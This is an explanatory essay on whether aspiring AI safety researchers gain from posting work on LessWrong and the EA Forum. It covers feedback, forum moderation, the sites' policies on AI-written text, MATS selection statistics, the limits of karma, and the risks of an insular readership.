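The number of types of AI safety activity an applicant had taken part in was almost no help to MATS in predicting whether mentors would want them. The analysis of AI safety engagement suggests asking instead what applicants had built, published or contributed. This fits Hobbhahn's advice and is a reason to finish one substantial project before signing up for a third introductory course.

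### What feedback can a newcomer expect?

Rejected applicants often learn little about why. Anthropic, for example, gives no feedback on resumes or interviews. A public post at least lets strangers say what is wrong with it.

A comment from someone with relevant experience can improve a post. Hobbhahn originally told readers that a rejection before the interview stage meant "You clearly aren't there yet", which might have put people off applying. Nanda replied in a short comment that he had screened many CVs and found the process very noisy. Hobbhahn changed the sentence to "You might not be there yet" and credited him. But Hobbhahn already ran a research organisation, and most people in the field have an opinion on his subject. An unknown writer's replication will interest fewer people, and experienced researchers may well ignore it, as Wentworth warned.

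Newcomers can also get answers by commenting on other people's posts. A recent graduate commented on Nanda's advice post on LessWrong to ask whether to spend hours, days or weeks choosing a research area. Nanda replied that trying some of the basics, perhaps in a weekend project, would probably teach them more than reading and thinking about the choice. The graduate admitted to doing too much reading and thinking.

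Votes are less informative than comments, because a writer can't tell from a low score whether the experiment was flawed, the title was dull or the subject was too specialised. Joseph Bloom's posts were not particularly popular, and he now leads a research team. Silence is even harder to interpret, and a newcomer can't tell from it whether the work is bad or correct. Even a sound replication may get little response because readers find nothing to argue about.

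A mentor can help much earlier, while there is still time to change the project. Nanda meets each pair of researchers he supervises for an hour and a half a week, and thinks that pressing people to abandon projects that aren't working is one of the most valuable things he does. In *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, 61% of participants said that at least half of the programme's value came from their mentor. There is no comparable figure for forum comments, but probably few writers would say the same about them. A mentor can also vouch for someone to an employer much better than a commenter who has read one post.

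A newcomer who shares a draft privately can choose who reads it, fix embarrassing mistakes before anyone else sees them, and is more likely to get a reply because they asked a particular person. Nanda thinks the best time to ask for comments is often when the write-up is still a bullet-point outline. But friends may be too kind, or may know too little about the subject to spot the problem.

The original paper's first author is the obvious choice for feedback on a replication, having usually done most of the work. Nanda recommends emailing first authors instead of famous senior researchers, who are less likely to have time. He suggests asking for something small, such as a chat about the paper, and linking to any research that builds on it. The newcomer with the failed probe could send the figure and ask whether the author has seen the same thing in small models.

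## Do weak posts, AI-written text and a narrow readership spoil the signal?

If many people post in order to get hired, researchers have more weak work to read through and learn less from each post. A manager who opens a link in an application can still judge that post on its own, but someone who hopes a researcher will come across their work or leave a useful comment is competing with everything else on the site.

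### How the forums filter new writers

Besides relying on votes, LessWrong has a team member review each new user's first post or comment before it appears. Since 2023 the team has listed rejected submissions on a public page, usually with a reason, so that anyone can check its decisions. *[New] Rejected Content Section*, which announced the page, sets a high bar for posts about AI because so many new users want to write about it. Common reasons for rejection are covering beginners' material, ignoring earlier discussion of the subject, and taking too long to get to the point. The team advises newcomers to keep their first post short.

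One moderator has said a first post is "kind of like a job application". Another suggested that people whose posts on AI fell short should read for about 16 hours, think for about four hours about one narrow question they can't yet answer, and then write up what they found. The replication of the failed probe would probably pass moderation, because it has new evidence and a three-sentence summary. Moderators might reject a grand theory of alignment, since they have even less time than employers to evaluate one.

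There is no official rejection rate, but comments on the site give a rough idea. In an early 2026 argument about AI-written text, a user counted 507 accepted posts in February. The same user found that moderators had rejected only about 12 submissions by hand for AI writing in six months, as software had caught most of the others. Elsewhere, a moderator estimated that the site received about a dozen obviously AI-written submissions a day. That would be about 340 in February, or two for every three accepted posts. The estimates come from different times, so the ratio is only a guess, but the filter evidently stops a lot. It also lets through about 18 posts a day, which is more than most hiring managers will read.

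The EA Forum's moderators also review first posts, but they put most that aren't spam on the front page. Tremlett and Francis explain in *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (2026) that the moderators have been moving weak and off-topic posts off the front page more often. One daily reader still complained that the full list of posts had become an "onslaught", mostly from brand-new accounts. The reader wanted to give real newcomers a chance but kept opening long posts that turned out to be AI-generated. This is bad for a newcomer with a sound result, because readers who have wasted enough time on posts by unknown authors will stop opening them.

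### What the AI-text rules allow

LessWrong's first rules on AI writing, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025), required established users who wrote with AI to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, check every claim and avoid typical AI-assistant style. The moderators later admitted that the last requirement had amounted to a ban, which they enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on everyone else.

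In March 2026 they replaced most of these rules. Under the new policy, set out in *New LessWrong Editor!*, AI-written text other than code has to go in a labelled block that names the model.

In May 2026, the EA Forum asked authors to disclose AI writing at the top of a post. Some people who had barely used AI added disclosures, while some low-effort AI posts opened with a claim that the author had substantially edited the text. In July, the team switched to automatic labels based on Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text an AI wrote. Authors can save a draft to see their label before posting, and can dispute it.

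| Use of AI | LessWrong | EA Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Finding facts and arguments, then writing in one's own words | Allowed without a label | Allowed without a label |
| Light editing | Allowed without a label | Allowed, and often too little to trigger a label |
| Writing or substantially rewriting the text | Only in a labelled block; software rejects posts that score above a threshold for unlabelled AI text | Allowed, but the site labels the post |
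| A new user's first post | No AI text, according to the 2025 page | Same rules, plus a moderator's review |

Under the slightly softer wording of the March announcement, a new user's first post on LessWrong is unlikely to be approved if it is mostly AI blocks. Either way, newcomers are better off writing their first post themselves.

### Why it matters who wrote the words

*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) argues that readers care mainly about the thinking that produced a text, and that LLM text had no such thinking behind it as of 2025. It concludes that people should not share LLM text as if somebody had written it. LessWrong's version of the argument is that the named author didn't produce the sentence, which holds whether or not an LLM can think. If a reader asks the author why they are so confident about a claim, the author may reread it and discover that they aren't. Heavy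 AI editing can cause the same problem by swapping words and adding qualifications that the author doesn't notice.

Employers have a particularly good reason to care whether AI wrote a post, because they need to know whose understanding it reflects. A reader who only wants to know whether a probe fails on negated statements can use a correct result whoever wrote it up. In a thread under *midtermist12's quick takes*, an EA Forum user points out that a long, well-structured text used to guarantee some effort and some familiarity with the subject. Text in the usual AI style could now come from hours of careful work or from a ten-word prompt.

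Nanda objected to LessWrong's new policy. He often dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini along with samples of his earlier writing, and edits the result. He thought the rules would have required him to label several of his popular posts, including his 2025 advice for newcomers to interpretability. He expected readers to treat a label as a sign of "slop", and said he would probably have broken the rule or published elsewhere.

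The moderators replied that his posts were fine. They had not considered dictation when they wrote the policy, and all four posts he listed scored zero on their detector. Nanda proposed letting authors declare that they stood by every word, but one moderator didn't trust people to judge this correctly, because even users with high karma had got it wrong.

Nanda's posts are also some evidence against the common complaint that nobody has seen good AI-assisted writing. Readers who liked them had no reason to suspect that an LLM was involved, so such successes are easy to miss. But he is an experienced researcher who starts with his own draft and can tell when the model has changed his meaning, which a newcomer is less likely to notice. The moderators have offered to look at borderline cases before publication, and a newcomer who depends on dictation should probably accept.

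Another critic thought the rules would discourage people from using AI agents for alignment research, because someone who spent weeks guiding an agent through a good project would have to persuade people to read a write-up that carried the same label as thoughtless AI output. A moderator answered that the site doesn't restrict the use of AI in research, and that models couldn't yet automate useful alignment research anyway. The second point was about the models of early 2026 and is probably out of date. The first is a good answer for someone looking for a job, because writing up weeks of work in one's own words takes perhaps another day, and the write-up is the part an employer is most likely to read.

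### What does a small project still prove?

Selection programmes now face the same problem with applications. For its summer 2026 round, MATS ran applicants' written answers through Pangram, which detects AI-written text. *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*, part of MATS's unsigned analysis of its selection process, reports that Pangram flagged at least one answer from 772 of 2,104 applicants (37%). It flagged between a third and a half of the answers to questions about particular research tracks, but only 7% of first writing samples and 12% of second ones. Writing samples are the part of the application most like a forum post, though only a few hundred applicants had one that Pangram could analyse.

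AI-sounding text went with worse results. On a question that nearly all of these applicants answered, mentors later ranked 9.7% of those whose answers looked human, meaning that they put them on a list of people they might take. They ranked 5.1% of those whose answers looked AI-written. The analysis can't show whether reviewers marked down the AI text or the answers were simply worse. Pangram also makes mistakes, and people who use AI to tidy up their English may be especially likely to suffer from them. MATS's analysis recommends a more explicit policy on AI use, partly for fairness. (MATS used AI on its own side too. An LLM screened out clearly unqualified applicants, and LLM-graded scores helped reduce the field to about 600.)

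AI agents can now do much of a project's coding as well as write its text. In the invented example above, a replication became worthless as a signal once half of the weaker applicants could produce one that looked just as careful. Agents make that situation much more likely. Supporters of small projects can reply that an employer still sees how the writer chose a question, and how they checked and defended the result.

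In a MATS work test, AI help was apparently enough to make applicants' research judgement look excellent on paper. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes the exercise, in which applicants evaluated a hypothetical research direction. MATS flagged 24 of the 393 people who took it for misusing AI. Their average score was 64.2, almost the same as the 64.4 of the 55 applicants in the top tier. Mentors ranked only three of the 24, compared with 26 of the 55, so evidence of cheating seems to have counted for more than the score. Nobody knows how many people in the top tier also cheated without being caught.

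The same could happen with the probe replication. Its most impressive step was running the code on the paper's original model, but an agent might well have suggested this and written the paragraph explaining why.

A live defence of the work is much harder to fake, because an interviewer can ask what result would have changed the writer's mind, or what the agent got wrong. But in the invented example, a 15-minute conversation with each applicant who had a replication would take about 24 hours for the 95 who had one before the weaker applicants caught up, and 125 hours for the 500 who had one afterwards. Few small organisations can spare 125 hours, so they will probably rely more on tests and references. For empirical research, MATS already tests applicants before mentors review them.

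Using AI is fair if the job involves AI tools. In his 2025 application task, Nanda let people use LLMs for both coding and writing because he wanted to see how well they would do with the tools they would actually use. But he warned that he would reject documents that read like LLM slop. He also allowed up to two extra hours for the summary alone because he values communication.

A project done under rules like these is still evidence of skill, though the skill is now getting sound research out of AI agents. It also has to be more ambitious, since an agent may finish in an afternoon what used to take a week. A newcomer can make such a post more convincing by describing which parts the agent did, which of its mistakes they caught and how they checked the rest. Someone could invent these details, but would struggle to defend them in even a short interview.

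Nanda's task can also favour people who look mediocre on paper. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* contains a hint of this. Mentors ranked eight of 14 applicants whose central scores were clearly below the bar, possibly through Nanda's separate process. That is too few people to show which method was right.

### Can karma pick out the good posts?

Votes are an imperfect way for a busy reader to sort posts, because karma was never a pure measure of quality and fluent prose is now easy to produce. One LessWrong moderator has seen what they considered obvious AI slop reach about 20 karma. In the comments on *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, a user compared two comments from the same discussion. The one written with Claude's help had 13 upvotes, and the one the user had written alone had one. A single pair of comments proves very little, though it would be surprising if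 polished prose didn't influence voters.

Karma also depends on how many people are interested in the subject. Thousands can have an opinion about where AI is heading, while perhaps a few dozen care whether a particular probe works on a small model. So an employer who ranked applicants by karma would tend to favour people who write commentary over people who run experiments.

Karma is still of some use. The moderator who complained about the 20-karma posts would trust people to publish AI-assisted writing if they had written, or obviously could write, several posts with more than 100 karma. Luck is less likely to explain several well-received posts than one. An employer judging a single technical post would learn more from a comment by someone who had tried to reproduce the result than from the post's karma.

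### Is the readership too narrow?

Even with perfect moderation, most readers would still come from one community. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes a field whose researchers and funders are concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, often know each other socially, and publish quickly in their own venues. It argues that their ideas therefore get too little outside scrutiny. (Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also one of the field's largest funders.) David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has written on LessWrong that some established academics think the site's users are very confident but know very little.

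The most practical danger for a newcomer is reinventing something that already exists. Transformer reports that researchers in natural language processing, the older study of how computers handle text, are frustrated with interpretability trainees who "rediscover" existing methods. Forum readers may not know the older work either, in which case they will praise the rediscovery and the author won't learn about the earlier work from the comments. One guide for undergraduates warns that anyone who reads only work posted or discussed on the Alignment Forum is probably "much too parochial". It also says that papers count for far more than grades in research, and treats a site like LessWrong as the fallback for a survey paper that isn't good enough for arXiv.

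The forums have advantages over academic venues. Hobbhahn told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in AI. Peer review also has a problem with AI-written text, because overworked reviewers increasingly use ChatGPT to do their reviews. According to the article, LessWrong also offers quick, detailed, good-faith discussions that are rare in traditional venues. Authors can still get outside reviewers by later turning a post into a workshop paper.

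Being known also helps a lot in a close community. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for his team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on people he already knows than "literally a random person from the internet". Posting is one of the few ways for someone far from Berkeley or London to become a little better known, but it works only with employers who read the forums. A university department may never have heard of the Alignment Forum, and if Krueger is right, a long history on LessWrong could even count against an applicant there.

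### What can posting cost the writer?

The main drawback of posting is the time it takes. The moderator's 20 hours of reading and thinking would take someone with ten hours a week two weeks, before they had written anything. They could complete Nanda's entire application task in the same 20 hours, and someone has asked to read that result. A person with little spare time is usually better off prioritizing an open application and posting the work afterwards if the rules allow it.

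Early mistakes can also stay public. LessWrong keeps rejected posts on a public list, though its team presents rejection as gentler than the old system because new users get a private-feeling note from a moderator instead of downvotes from a crowd. Few employers are likely to look for rejected posts, and correcting a published mistake may even count in the author's favour. Anyone worried can post under a pseudonym, as many forum users do, and tell employers later which account is theirs, but until then nobody will connect the posts with their name.

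Posting opinions is riskier than posting experiments, especially for people who want to work in government or politics. A civil service department or a legislator's office might search for a candidate's name and find remarks that seemed ordinary on LessWrong but look strange or inflammatory elsewhere. The site also hosts posts on transhumanism and what Transformer calls "techno-eugenics", so a candidate might have to explain why they post there. It is unknown how often candidates lose jobs over this. Someone who wants a policy career can avoid most of the risk by posting technical results or careful analyses of particular laws, and keeping their more provocative opinions for private conversations.
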